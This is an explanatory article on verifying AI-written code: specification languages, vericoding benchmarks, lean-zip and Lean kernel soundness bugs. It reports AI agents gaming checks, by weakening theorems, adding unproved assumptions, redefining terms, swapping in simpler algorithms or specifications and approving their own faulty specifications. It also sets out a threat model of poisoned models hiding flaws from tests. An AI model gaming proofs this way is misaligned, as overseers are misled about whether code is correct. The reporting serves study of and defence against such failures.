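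They began by studying which bugs a reader could see in such a text. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek V4 Flash attempted 148 difficult Python tasks, and the researchers translated the resulting programs into documentation. Two experienced programmers judged that 169 of Opus's 203 bugs and 156 of DeepSeek's 191 were visible in the documentation. The others mostly concerned details of Python and its libraries. Between 44% and 47% of the visible bugs arose because the request was incomplete. For example, a program might quietly return a fallback value when the user expected an error, much as the heating controller read a missing temperature as zero.

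The two programmers could see the failed tests and error messages. Bugs are much easier to spot when you already know what went wrong, so the figure of just over 80% is better treated as a rough upper limit on what users would find.

In the full system, a model writes Python from the user's request, and fixed rules translate most of the program into English sentences. The grammar gives each sentence only one possible structure. For example, a condition on a list becomes "At this point, assume that unsorted_score_list.length > 0". Library calls are an exception. Their names often mean little to outsiders, so a model writes a short phrase describing what each call does, while the rules still fix its inputs and where its result goes.

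A model then splits the request into requirements and links each one to the matching lines of documentation. It looks for requirements with no matching line, lines that nobody asked for, pairs that disagree, and choices that the request left open. The user sees these lines with a question about each, such as what the heating controller should do when a reading is missing. They can accept the suggested change, keep the text, or explain what they meant, and the model then repairs the code.

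The documentation can also include properties that the model wrote as part of the code, for example that sorting a list keeps all its items. Once the user approves these properties, a tool called CrossHair searches for inputs that break them. It uses bounded model checking, which explores every path a program can take up to some limit, so it covers far more cases than ordinary tests but none beyond the limit. Another model checks the library calls, and it can make mistakes.

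### How well the corrections worked

The share of programs that passed every test rose from 28.7–73.2% to 65.4–93.5%, depending on the model and the benchmark. Much of the questions' benefit came from the links between request and documentation. On a harder set of tasks, GPT-5.4 scored 91.9% with the links and 72.3% without them.

However, language models played the users in these tests, and they had the correct solution. They could answer only the questions they were asked, and human judges gave their answers marks close to those for real people's answers. But a real user who never thought about missing readings may not have a correct answer to give, so the scores are probably too high.

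Yuan and colleagues also ran a study with four experienced programmers and four people with little experience. They chose eight tasks that GPT-5.4 had failed at first. Each person used verifiable literate programming for two tasks and three rival methods for the rest. The success rate with verifiable literate programming was between the two models' results with simulated users, and participants rated it highest for finding problems and understanding the code. It slowed them down noticeably on short tasks. The 16 attempts with the method were too few to show whether the less experienced users did as well as the programmers.

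### Who can judge the text

Djinnlang's readers need some training. Its specifications look like ordinary code, which makes them easy to skim but can also mislead. The lines are all true at once, so their order usually doesn't matter. An `if` without an `else` leaves the output undecided when its condition is false, whereas in most languages it means "otherwise do nothing". The compiler will often reject such an `if` because the output is undecided.

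Even programmers often miss errors in this kind of text. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers judged whether statements written by models correctly described what a function returned. They judged 74% of the correct statements accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were about equally confident in both cases. One statement in the paper describes a function that looks in a list for two numbers closer together than a given limit. The statement leaves out pairs of equal numbers, so it wrongly rejects the correct answer when a list contains the same number twice. It also checks nothing when the function finds no close pair. Djinnlang would catch the second fault as an ambiguity, but a reader would have to notice many other faults.

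In the experiment, adding an explanation in English gave no overall benefit, and poor explanations made people more confident. Verifiable literate programming could have the same problem, although its text should be more accurate because rules produce most of it. Yuan and colleagues did not test its accuracy separately. A more serious weakness is that users mainly see the lines a model has flagged. If that model has the same misunderstanding as the one that wrote the code, the user may never look at the faulty line.

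People may find examples easier to judge than specifications. TiCoder shows users a sample input and output, and they say whether the output is right. Lahiri reports a study in which 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84% of the time with TiCoder and 40% of the time without it. But in the tests by Yuan and colleagues, verifiable literate programming produced more correct programs on general tasks.

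### Is a complete specification just a program?

In *A sufficiently detailed spec is code* (Haskell for all, 2026), Gabriella Gonzalez argues that a document precise enough to produce working code reliably has to turn into code, or something very like it. Gonzalez's example is Symphony, an OpenAI program for managing coding agents, which comes with a specification that agents can build it from. The specification is a sixth as long as OpenAI's own code and includes database fields, formulas for delays between attempts, and pseudocode. Even so, when Gonzalez asked Claude Code to build Symphony from it in Haskell, the result had several bugs and got stuck on a simple task.

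Computer scientists have long argued about whether a specification can serve as a program. The logician Robert Kowalski held that a complete specification and a program differ only in efficiency. Paulson and Smith, in *Logic Programming, Functional Programming, and Inductive Definitions*, answered that this difference can be enormous. Kowalski's sorting program swaps any two items that are out of order, and would need a much cleverer compiler to be useful. Hayes and Jones argued in 1989 that specifications should state properties and leave out the method, even if that meant a computer couldn't run them. Fuchs (1992), in *Specifications Are (Preferably) Executable*, replied that a computer could run many of them by trying possible answers until one met the specification. To sort ten items this way, a computer might have to try up to 3.6 million orderings, and for twenty items, more than two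 quintillion.

Henniger and colleagues accept that their specifications are programs. The best reply to Gonzalez is that a specification can be a program and still be easier to check than the program the computer runs. A Sudoku specification mostly states the rules of the puzzle, while a fast solver needs a search method that a reader would have to follow step by step. A model inside the compiler can supply that method, so the specification can leave it out.

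The line counts support this reply only in part:

| Program | Specification | GPT-6 Astra, first version | GPT-6 Astra, optimised | Claude Fable 5.1, first version | Claude Fable 5.1, optimised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku solver | 70 | 76 | 197 | 303 | 448 |
| File compressor | 81 | 72 | 210 | 448 | 545 |
| Interpreter for a small language | 166 | 187 | 359 | 257 | 1,440 |

The specifications save almost no reading compared with the shortest code, and the compressor's specification is longer than its shortest program. They save reading when the code is optimised for speed. Claude's optimised compressor handled four megabytes of text in 0.63 seconds, compared with 25.6 seconds for GPT-6 Astra's, and a person can accept either after reading the same 81 lines of specification. But all the work on the three programs would have cost about $1,026 at list prices with Claude, compared with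 $47 with GPT-6 Astra.

Djinnlang's translator is closer to everyday software, and its specification has 4,088 lines, compared with 4,715 lines of code. Some of that length is deliberate repetition, but much of it comes from error messages and procedures that must happen in a set order. Gonzalez's objection is strongest for this kind of program, because the simplest way to specify a step is often to write the code for it. The specification still has one advantage over code of the same length, because the compiler searches it for gaps and contradictions.

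Verifiable literate programming translates most of the code piece by piece, rather than trying to make the whole text much shorter, and uses questions to direct the user's attention. With GPT-5.4, it generated an average of about nine questions per general programming task and 86 per finance task, or roughly one for every four lines of code. At that rate, a change of 4,000 lines would produce about 1,000 questions. More than a third of the questions in the tests led to no change in the code, so a user with hundreds left to answer might well start accepting suggestions without reading them.

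### Speed, security and appearance

A Djinnlang proof covers what a program outputs, but not how long it takes or how much memory it needs. GPT-6 Astra's first compressor met its specification but crashed on all three large files the researchers tried. A hostile model could write code that becomes very slow on certain inputs. An attacker might also work out a secret key from small differences in running time. Henniger and colleagues plan to let programmers set limits on running time, but they expect that Djinnlang still won't be able to handle code that must resist the most precise timing attacks. Djinnlang also can't describe simultaneous operations that share data, such as two transfers drawing on one account.

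In verifiable literate programming, users can easily overlook a missing security check that nobody requested, because there is no line about it to read. If a user requests a feature for deleting comments without specifying who may delete them, the user depends on the model to ask. The system missed a similar omission in one benchmark task, where the tests required Python's logging tools but the request didn't mention them.

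The two designs have different problems with what a program displays. Djinnlang currently requires a programmer to specify even the exact wording of an error message, though the researchers may relax this. Restricted English can list the instructions that draw a chart, but the user would learn more by looking at the chart.

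## Tests of whether models write correct proofs and correct specifications

Suppose the specification for a function that sorts numbers requires only that no number in the output is smaller than the one before it. An agent can meet this specification with a function that always returns an empty list. An empty list has nothing out of order, so the proof is trivial and the checker accepts it.

If the specification for a sorting function requires only that the output be in order and as long as the input, the function could turn 3, 1, 3 into 0, 0, 0. Also requiring the output to contain the same values as the input would still allow 1, 1, 3. The specification must require each value to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input, which leaves 1, 3, 3 as the only acceptable answer.

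Even this specification may leave out something the bank wanted. If a program that meets it sorts payments by date, two payments from the same day can swap places. A statement might then show a withdrawal before the deposit that covered it, making the account look overdrawn when it never was. The specification also sets no limit on running time. *P³* (2026), a study of agents that write code and proofs together, found that agents sometimes met specifications with impractical programs, including some whose running time grows exponentially.

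A program can meet its specification without doing what people intended. A specification is faithful if it matches that intention. Researchers test separately whether models can prove that code meets a given specification and whether they can write faithful specifications.

### Proofs for a supplied specification

In vericoding, a person supplies a formal specification and a model writes both the code and the proof. Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, collected 12,504 specifications: 7,141 in Lean, 3,029 in Dafny and 2,334 in Verus. They tested nine models on specifications that passed their quality checks. Each model usually had five attempts at a problem and saw the error messages after each failure.

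| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 68% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Verus | 44% | 31% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 18% (GPT-5) |

People usually quote the middle column, but no single model did that well. The researchers inspected a sample of the successful solutions and found that about 9% of the specifications were too weak and another 15% were poor translations from other languages. Some successful solutions therefore proved less than the benchmark's designers intended.

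Dafny and Verus pass most of the proof to a solver, so the model mainly has to supply hints such as loop invariants, which are statements that remain true each time a loop repeats. In Lean, the model usually has to build more of the argument itself, and it may use a lemma that doesn't exist. Models had also seen far more Lean code for mathematics than for program verification. Verus is harder than Dafny partly because it checks Rust code, whose integers have a fixed size. A model that adds two integers in Verus has to prove that the total fits, whereas Dafny's ordinary integers have no limit.

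The problems differed between languages, so these scores are not a fair comparison. *AlgoVeri* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses matching specifications for 77 textbook algorithms in Dafny, Verus and Lean. Gemini 3 Flash solved 40.3% in Dafny, 24.7% in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. GPT-5.3 Codex solved 42.9% in Dafny and 11.7% in each of the others. Both models still scored highest in Dafny when the problems matched, but only Gemini 3 Flash scored lower in Lean than in Verus.

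Those scores exclude programs that passed the verifier but cheated or used a simpler algorithm than the one requested. A language model judged which programs to exclude, and removed 12 of the 43 Dafny programs by Gemini that the verifier had accepted.

### Near-perfect scores on small programs

Tegmark (2025) predicted in a November talk, *Provably Safe AI*, that the vericoding scores would soon get much better. Less than a year later, models could prove nearly everything in several benchmarks of small programs, at least when given both the code and the specification.

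The clearest example is VeriContest, a set of 1,007 programming-contest problems in Rust. When it appeared in May 2026, the best model, GPT-5.5, produced an acceptable Verus proof on its first attempt for about 14% of the problems. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues translated the code and specifications into Lean. Claude Opus 5.5 then proved all 1,325 resulting theorems, at a median of 3.4 minutes and $1.20 each. The researchers work for Asymptotic, which verifies code for customers.

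One of the problems is to reverse the digits of a number. The code repeatedly takes the last digit from one number and adds it to the end of another. Starting from 123, the pair goes from 123 and 0 to 12 and 3, then 1 and 32, and finally 0 and 321. The model had to find the invariant, which is that continuing from any of these pairs leads to the same final answer. It then proved the invariant by induction, which took about two minutes and 150 lines of Lean.

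Newer models and more feedback both contributed to the improvement. Opus 5.5 could submit a proof up to 40 times and run Lean freely in between, whereas GPT-5.5 had one attempt. Serbanuta and colleagues also gave Opus 5.5 the original Verus task for the 50 problems with the longest published proofs. It succeeded on 18 at the first attempt and on 49 within ten, although it may have seen the published proofs in training. Reasoning also matters. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 had the best score of the models tested with reasoning switched off, but solved only 24.6% of a selection of the vericoding benchmark's Lean problems.

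So on small problems, hand-built proofs no longer put Lean at much of a disadvantage. They also have an advantage, because anyone can recheck a Lean proof from its file, while a result from Verus is a solver's verdict that nobody can recheck outside Verus. (A flaw in Lean's own checker could still let a false proof through.)

*Cost-Efficient Theorem Proving via Agent Orchestration in Program Verification* (Yao, Holzer and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results with a system that chooses which part of a proof to work on and how much to spend on it. The system proved every problem in two Lean benchmarks and up to 93.5% of those in AlgoVeri. The task was easier than the one Zhao and colleagues set, because the models didn't have to write the code.

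Agents have also become good at completing single proofs from larger projects. In *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification*, Lwin (2026) gave Claude Code and Codex 100 proofs to complete from real Lean projects. Without special tools, they completed between 93 and 100, depending on the model and settings.

Whole projects are harder. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 43 projects containing 2,705 specifications between them, with 90 minutes for each project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, wrote and fully proved 27 of the projects. It met 87% of the specifications, but a single failure left a project incomplete. The agents struggled most where many proofs depended on shared facts that they first had to discover and prove. Newer models might do better.

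In three of those projects, agents succeeded partly by replacing the original algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that still met every specification.

Agents can also cheat by changing what they have to prove. Yao and colleagues saw general coding agents add an unproved assumption or weaken the theorem. Lwin describes a subtler trick, redefining a term in the theorem. `IsGreatest` normally means that a number belongs to a set and no member is larger. An agent could redefine it to mean only that the number belongs to the set. The theorem would look the same, but "7 is the greatest" would now be true of any set containing 7.

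### Specifications that models write

Models have had more trouble writing specifications from descriptions in ordinary language. *Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 581 contest problems. The best, Gemini 3.1 Pro, wrote specifications that passed all the tests for 77.8% of the problems, followed by GPT-5.3 Codex with 57.8%.

Most of GPT-5.3 Codex's failures don't seem to come from misunderstanding the problem. Of the 187 problems for which it wrote a faulty specification, it could solve 153 correctly in Python. Specifications may be harder to write because they have to rule out every wrong answer as well as allow right ones, while a program only has to produce a right answer.

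Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *VerusEval*, examined specifications that had already passed the verifier. Four systems using various models made 13,716 attempts to write contracts and proofs for 762 Rust programs. Verus accepted about half of the attempts, and the researchers put 7,081 accepted contracts through three checks:

- whether the contract is empty, because it allows no inputs or permits any output
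- whether it gives the right verdict on sample inputs and outputs
- whether Verus can prove it equivalent to a reference contract for the same program

Only 42.3% of the accepted contracts passed all three checks, while 53.5% failed at least one and the rest were inconclusive. But a contract could fail the third check and still be correct, because Verus may not have found a proof of equivalence. For about 1,700 contracts there was firmer evidence of a fault, usually a concrete counterexample. So roughly a quarter of the accepted contracts were probably faulty, and nearly 30% more were doubtful.

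One faulty contract was for a function that should return the shortest list in a collection. It required the result to be as short as the shortest list but did not require it to come from the collection. Given the lists [1, 2] and [3], the function could return [9] and still satisfy the contract.

Verus could prove that 599 of the doubtful contracts allowed everything the reference did, but not that they were as strict. For another 1,599, it could prove that they were as strict but not that they allowed everything the reference did, so the reference itself may have been missing something. The researchers reviewed 61 suspicious references and found likely defects in 36. One reference, for a function that finds the smallest number in a list, never required that number to be in the list. Eleven contracts written by five different models all included that requirement.

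A higher acceptance rate didn't reliably mean better contracts. Of two systems tested with GPT-4o, AutoVerus got 77.0% of its programs accepted and StarVerus got 73.4%. However, about 13% of the AutoVerus contracts permitted any output at all, compared with 0.4% for StarVerus. The models in this study are old, and current ones would probably write better contracts.

### Proofs about a translated program

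Much AI-written code is in Python, which Dafny, Verus and Lean can't check directly. In *TrustedCode*, Danial and Khan (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4 translate ten Python functions into the language of Why3, a verification tool that uses solvers. The model also wrote the specifications and had up to ten attempts to correct errors.

The model succeeded with nine functions. Those with simple choices took 1.5 attempts on average, and those with the most complex loops took 5.5. It never managed bubble sort, a simple sorting method. About half of its errors, such as calling libraries that don't exist, came from gaps in its knowledge, and another 30% were mistakes in Why3's syntax. A newer model with a good manual would probably avoid many of these.

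The way the model succeeded is more worrying. When it couldn't prove a complicated specification, it used the simplest one instead. It also changed the programs as it translated them from Python. In a function that adds up a list, it replaced the loop with a different method, and in a search function it replaced decimal numbers with whole numbers. Why3's proofs are about the translation, and TrustedCode doesn't check that the translation behaves like the original Python, so the proofs may not apply to the program that people will run.

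### Has the bottleneck moved?

*The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026) argues that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes writing the specification and describing the program accurately in mathematics. Palina Tolmach and Natalie Klaus work for Runtime Verification, a company that sells formal verification. They were responding to Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code at Anthropic. Cherny had asked Opus 5.5 to formalise some of Anthropic's code, which led to 16 pull requests fixing bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus welcome this as a way to find bugs, but say it doesn't establish that the code is correct.

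An AI-written description of a program may not match the code. When researchers asked Claude to describe how the etcd database keeps its servers in agreement, the model largely reproduced the appendix of a well-known paper on the general method. The description passed every check but had little to do with etcd.

They also worry that a theorem can be true but useless. One example is the false claim that if 3ˣ = 5, then 3ˣ⁺² = 51. The correct value is 45, because adding two to the exponent multiplies the result by nine. An AI system translated the claim into Lean but made x a whole number. No whole number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, and anything follows from an impossible assumption, so Lean could accept a proof of the translated claim.

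The company has an interest in this argument because it sells the work it says remains difficult. But the results on VeriContest support the argument for small programs. In May, GPT-5.5 wrote acceptable specifications for 48% of the problems and proofs for 14%, so proofs were the harder part. By October, Opus 5.5 could write proofs for all of them. Serbanuta and colleagues did not ask it to write the specifications from the English descriptions, so it may also be better than GPT-5.5 at that. On whole projects, the agents tested by Ye and colleagues still had a lot of trouble with the proofs.

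### Ways to check a specification

The simplest method is to try the specification on examples. Agarwal and colleagues illustrate this with a function that returns the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from zero, or −1 if the number is missing.

| Fault in the specification | Example that exposes it |
|---|---|
| Requires every item to be larger than the last | It rejects the valid list 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 |
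| Doesn't require a sorted list | It accepts the list 3, 2, 3 |
| Never allows −1 | It rejects the right answer when 24 is missing |
| Allows any position that holds the number | It accepts position 3 for 20, which first appears at position 1 |

Examples that a specification should reject are as important for testing it as valid inputs with correct answers. Without them, GPT-5.3 Codex would have scored 77% instead of 58%. Agarwal and colleagues took many of the examples to reject from a contest site where competitors try to break each other's programs. A company could use wrong results from its old bug reports. It shouldn't rely on a model's opinion instead, since GPT-5.3 Codex approved 49 of 191 faulty specifications that it had written itself.

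Each invalid input should break only one rule. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, removing the rule that a list's stated length must be above zero went unnoticed because every invalid input also gave the wrong length.

Another method is to write deliberately broken programs and see whether the specification rejects their output. For sorting, one program might return an empty list, another the unchanged input, and a third might drop repeated numbers. This works like mutation testing, except that it tests the specification. Running the broken programs is better than asking an agent to prove them correct, because the agent might fail to find a proof even when the specification allows the fault. In a related check on some of their hardest problems, Zhao and colleagues removed one condition at a time from the specification and confirmed that this allowed unwanted behaviour, which shows that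 each condition is needed but not that the list is complete.

A slow but obviously correct program allows a more thorough check of a specification. For sorting, the numbers 1, 2 and 3 make 121 lists of up to four items, which gives 14,641 ways to pair an input with a possible output. A computer can sort each list by trying every order, then compare the results with what the specification accepts. A correct specification accepts exactly 121 pairs, one for each input. The specification that requires only ordered output accepts 4,235. This method works less well when an input has many acceptable outputs, because the slow program may produce only one of them.

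Running the original program and its formal version on the same generated inputs, as Tolmach and Klaus suggest, can also expose a bad translation. Serbanuta and colleagues did this for 105 of their programs and found no disagreement in 19,555 cases. Running the same check on TrustedCode's search function, with some decimal numbers among the inputs, might have shown whether the switch to whole numbers mattered.

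A proof tool can also look for specifications that no program could meet, as Djinnlang's compiler does. While building their benchmark, Ye and colleagues let agents submit proofs that a specification was impossible to meet, and found several errors that human reviewers had missed. Finding one input that satisfies a specification's assumptions is enough to rule out impossible assumptions like 3ˣ = 5.

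These methods would reveal the swapped payments only if the examples included two payments on the same day and gave their correct order. It would therefore help if someone who deals with customers' bank statements chose some of the examples.

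## A compression library proved correct in Lean, and the faults found around the proof

Compression is easier to specify than payroll or bank statements because everybody agrees on the main requirement, which is that unpacking a compressed file must return the original. That made it a good test of whether agents could write real software and prove it correct. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, an engineer at the Lean Focused Research Organization (FRO), which develops Lean, had Claude rebuild zlib, a C library that many programs use to compress data. According to Leonardo de Moura's essay *When AI Writes the World's Software, Who Verifies It?*, Claude had no special training in theorem proving and needed very little human guidance.

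The agents first wrote a readable version in Lean, which passed zlib's existing tests. They then stated and proved theorems about it. In late February they were still working on a faster version and on proving it equivalent to the readable one. By April the library, lean-zip, could also unpack ZIP and tar archives.

### The theorem and its limits

This is the main theorem. The explanations after the dashes are additions.

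```
theorem zlib_decompressSingle_compress        -- the theorem's name
    (data : ByteArray)                        -- any sequence of bytes
    (level : UInt8)                           -- any compression level
    (hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)  -- under one gigabyte
    :
    ZlibDecode.decompressSingle               -- decompress the result of
      (ZlibEncode.compress data level)        -- compressing the data,
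      = .ok data                              -- and get the data back
```

The data can be anything, such as a photo or a spreadsheet. The level is a setting that trades speed for smaller files. zlib normally offers levels 0 to 9, but the theorem covers every `UInt8` value, which is any whole number from 0 to 255. In the last line, `.ok` means that decompression finished without an error, so a decompressor that always returned an error would not satisfy the theorem.

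`hsize` is the assumption that the data takes up less than 1,073,741,824 bytes, or one gigabyte. This limit comes from the proof, not from the zlib format. To prove things about a function in Lean, you normally have to show that it always finishes. One way to guarantee this is to give the function "fuel", a counter that falls at each step and stops the function at zero. The proof then has to show that the fuel won't run out too early, and the agents chose a size for which they could show this. De Moura thinks a human engineer would probably have removed the limit. lean-zip may handle a five-gigabyte backup correctly, but the theorem doesn't cover data that large.

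The theorem also doesn't require the compressed file to be smaller. It would still be true if both functions returned their input unchanged. This is one reason the ordinary tests matter, since they check that lean-zip behaves like the original library.

A more important gap is that most compressed files come from other programs. The format allows several ways to store the same data. For example, a program can store "abcabc" as six letters, or as "abc" followed by an instruction to go back three letters and copy three. The theorem shows that lean-zip can read whatever its own compressor produces, but by itself it doesn't cover files that other programs compressed or that an attacker has deliberately damaged. The agents proved similar theorems for the gzip format and for DEFLATE, the compression method both formats use, but any theorem about compressing and then decompressing has this gap.

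### De Moura's case for an independent checker

De Moura uses lean-zip to argue for requiring a proof before trusting code written by AI. Someone who tampers with a model's training data, or takes over the service that runs it, could plant subtle flaws in everything the model writes. They could also study a project's tests and choose flaws that the tests miss, and reviewers can't reliably spot deliberately hidden flaws.

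The checker then has to be very trustworthy. De Moura argues that it should be small and open source, and that no single company should control it. The company that sells the AI should not also supply the checker, because it would lose sales whenever the checker rejected its agent's work. Other people should also write their own checkers in different languages, so that a mistake in one shows up as a disagreement with the others.

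This is a good argument for keeping the checker separate, and de Moura writes that the effort would still have succeeded if something better than Lean came along. The kernel is small, but anyone who runs lean-zip must also trust the compiler and the runtime, which is C++ code that manages memory and files for every Lean program.

### 105 million attempts to break it

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an April 2026 attempt to break lean-zip. The author removed the theorems, the documentation and the optional links to the original C library, then gave the remaining code to a Claude agent. The author didn't tell the agent that the code had proofs, in case that made it give up early.

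The agent ran 16 fuzzers at once for about 19 hours on six parts of the library, including the compressor and the code that reads ZIP, gzip and tar files. It also wrote 48 test files modelled on known attacks on zlib. Other tools checked for memory faults, in which a program reads or writes outside the memory it has reserved. Attackers can sometimes use such faults to take over a computer.

In total the fuzzers ran the program 105,823,818 times, roughly 1,500 times a second. The agent found no memory faults in lean-zip's own code, but it found two other problems.

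One fault was in the code that reads archives. The agents that wrote lean-zip had proved nothing about this part of the library. A ZIP archive lists the size of each file inside it, and lean-zip reserved that much memory without comparing the figure with the size of the archive. A 156-byte archive that listed its contents as several exabytes (billions of gigabytes) therefore crashed the program. The standard `unzip` tool checks the figure first. If a website used lean-zip to unpack its users' uploads, one such file could crash it.

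The other problem was a memory fault in Lean's runtime. When a program allocates an array of bytes, the runtime adds 24 bytes for its own records. Computers store sizes in a fixed number of digits, so a total that is too large starts again from zero. In a one-byte number, which can't exceed 255, adding 24 to 255 gives 23. When the requested size was the largest 64-bit number, the total also wrapped around to 23, so the runtime reserved about 23 bytes and then let the program read far more data into them. Every version of Lean 4 up to then had this fault, and a fix was awaiting approval when the article appeared.

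zlib has had memory faults for decades, so their absence from lean-zip is a real improvement. It is less clear that the proofs deserve the credit. The archive reader had no theorems, and the agent found no memory faults in that code either. Lean normally stops a program from reading past the end of an array whether or not anyone has proved anything about it, and the agent itself mainly credited Lean's type system. To measure what the proofs added, somebody would have to run the same attack on an unverified compression library written in Lean. The agent's tools also looked for crashes and memory faults, not wrong output, so the 105 million runs were not much of a test of the theorem.

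The article compares these results with tests that Yang and colleagues published in 2011. They tested CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof, using Csmith, the program generator that Regehr's group later used on Claude's C compiler. They found no bugs in the stages that the proof covered, but found some in a stage that it didn't. Testing of verified software should therefore start with the parts that have no proofs.

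### A false proof that passed two checkers

lean-zip's proofs also depend on the kernel, and people found serious flaws there in July. On 25 July 2026 Ramana Kumar published a "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, produced with AI help. The conjecture concerns a simple procedure: halve a number if it is even, or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat. Starting from 6 gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Collatz conjectured that every starting number eventually reaches 1, and extensive testing had never found an exception.

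The disproof was invalid because it exploited a flaw in the kernel, but both Lean and nanoda, a separate checker that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust, accepted it. Three days later Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of "False", a statement that can never be true. That is far worse than one wrong theorem, because anything follows from a contradiction. With this flaw, somebody could also have "proved" that the faulty transfer function never loses money.

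*Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had missed a check. For certain complicated definitions of data types, the kernel generates a second definition and checks that instead. Part of the original could be lost in this step, and the kernel never checked that part. The bug was in the program that applied the rules of Lean's logic, not in the rules themselves. Ordinary Lean code couldn't trigger it, because an earlier stage catches the error. Triggering it took metaprogramming (code that generates other Lean code), which could pass a bad definition straight to the kernel.

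nanoda did check the part that the kernel missed, but it had an unrelated flaw of its own. Its developers had already fixed that flaw, and the disproof got past a version that was a week old. It worked because the expression that the kernel never examined was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Kumar thought the timing was a coincidence but couldn't rule out that the AI model had seen the public report of nanoda's flaw.

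The FRO had a fix ready an hour after Gopinathan's report and released it the same day. The release note, Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026), warns that the flaw also worked against comparator, the tool Lean recommends for checking proofs that might be malicious.

Patrick Hulin had found another flaw that month with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026), though it didn't get past comparator. Daniel Selsam of OpenAI then used a cybersecurity AI model to find more mistakes in the kernel. The FRO fixed them all, and nanoda had caught every one.

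Some people suggested restricting metaprogramming so that nobody could write such an attack. De Moura replied that an attacker could also edit Lean's compiled proof files or alter the computer's memory, so the kernel has to reject bad definitions without help from earlier stages. That seems right, because if the kernel relied on those stages, they would all become part of the trusted base.

### Is a second checker worth having?

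Lean stores complete proofs so that other programs can recheck them. Lawrence Paulson, who created the rival proof assistant Isabelle, argues in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that this is unnecessary, because letting only the kernel create theorems is protection enough. He knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that a kernel had accepted. He compared stored proofs to a spare car that you tow everywhere, only to find that it won't start when you need it. Lean's *Frequently Asked Questions* says that stored proofs slow things down less than people assume, partly because Lean usually doesn't load the proofs of theorems it imports.

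Paulson was right about the Collatz proof. Two days after Paulson wrote, de Moura reported that nanoda had caught all the flaws Selsam found, which counts against the broader objection. However, Selsam found them by attacking the kernel, not because nanoda had rejected a proof that someone believed, so Paulson could fairly say that his challenge still stands.

A second checker protects well against honest mistakes, because an accidental error would have to hit a flaw in both programs at once. It protects less well against someone who finds a flaw in each and combines them. The number of checkers also matters less than how differently they were written. A third checker, lean4lean, had the same flaw as the official kernel because its author had copied that part of the design.

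### When compiled code disagrees with its definition

Lean's kernel can check a calculation by working through the definitions step by step. Lean can also compile the calculation, run it and accept the answer as a fact, which is much faster but adds the compiler to the trusted base.

In September, while testing a new way of reviewing code with GPT-5.6, the security company Trail of Bits found a case where the two methods disagreed. The company's *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* explains that the fault was in a basic function that extracts part of a text. For one extreme input, the function's definition gave an empty text, but the compiled code returned the whole text. The company used this contradiction to construct an invalid proof of Fermat's Last Theorem.

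Unlike the July flaw, this one was outside the kernel. When a proof relies on compiled evaluation, Lean records the answer as an extra axiom, an assumption it accepts without proof. Anyone who asked Lean to list the axioms behind the false theorem would have seen the extra one. A user who didn't check would have been misled, because the editor still showed the blue marks that normally indicate a finished proof. Lean's developers fixed the resulting memory problem about three hours after the report, and the disagreement itself within five days.

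A mathematician can avoid such faults by refusing proofs with extra axioms, but that wouldn't be enough for lean-zip, because its theorem is about definitions and its users run compiled code. If the compiled code didn't match the definitions, the program could return the wrong data even though the proof was valid and the list of axioms looked normal.

One way to look for such disagreements is to run both versions on the same inputs, and a much larger project does this for every function it copies. *Formalizing CPython* (Andrews and Zhang, 2026) describes how Claude Opus 5.5 agents copied functions into Lean from CPython, the C program that runs almost all Python code. The agents test each copy against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs before they try to prove anything, and a second agent has to approve the result. By 9 November they had finished 4,071 functions, about 16% of CPython,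 in 613,318 lines of Lean.

The work also led to 418 bug reports. Most of the bugs are small, but about 55 let ordinary Python code crash Python or corrupt its memory. Anyone can confirm a bug by running the real program, so these findings don't depend on the copy matching the original perfectly.

### Checkers with proofs of their own

In October Lean gained a command, `lake check`, that rechecks a finished project with the official kernel in a sandbox, which limits what the code can do to the rest of the computer. A stricter setting adds four other checkers, including nanoda, lean4lean and a new one called con-leche (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

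con-leche comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Joachim Breitner of the FRO had first tried to build a checker that justified every step it took in set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. It could handle a good part of Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, but all the extra work made it too slow, according to Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*. con-leche avoids that work because its proof covers the checker as a whole. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has an interpretation in set theory, so con-leche could accept a contradiction only if set theory contained one. It checks all 2.5 million lines of Mathlib in about 100 seconds.

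Such a proof rules out mistakes like the missing check in July. It doesn't rule out a repeat of April's runtime fault, because con-leche is a Lean program and uses the same runtime. Breitner therefore had an AI system translate con-leche into Rust and used another tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same method. For both programs to accept a false proof, it would probably have to exploit a fault in Lean's compiler or runtime and a matching fault in Rust's.

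Claude wrote con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision. Claude also wrote lean-zip, so the same company's model has now produced both a program and one of the checkers for it. This is uncomfortably close to the arrangement de Moura warned against in February. The conflict is less serious because anyone can inspect con-leche and Lean's official kernel has checked its proof, though a flaw in the kernel could, in principle, hide a flaw in con-leche.

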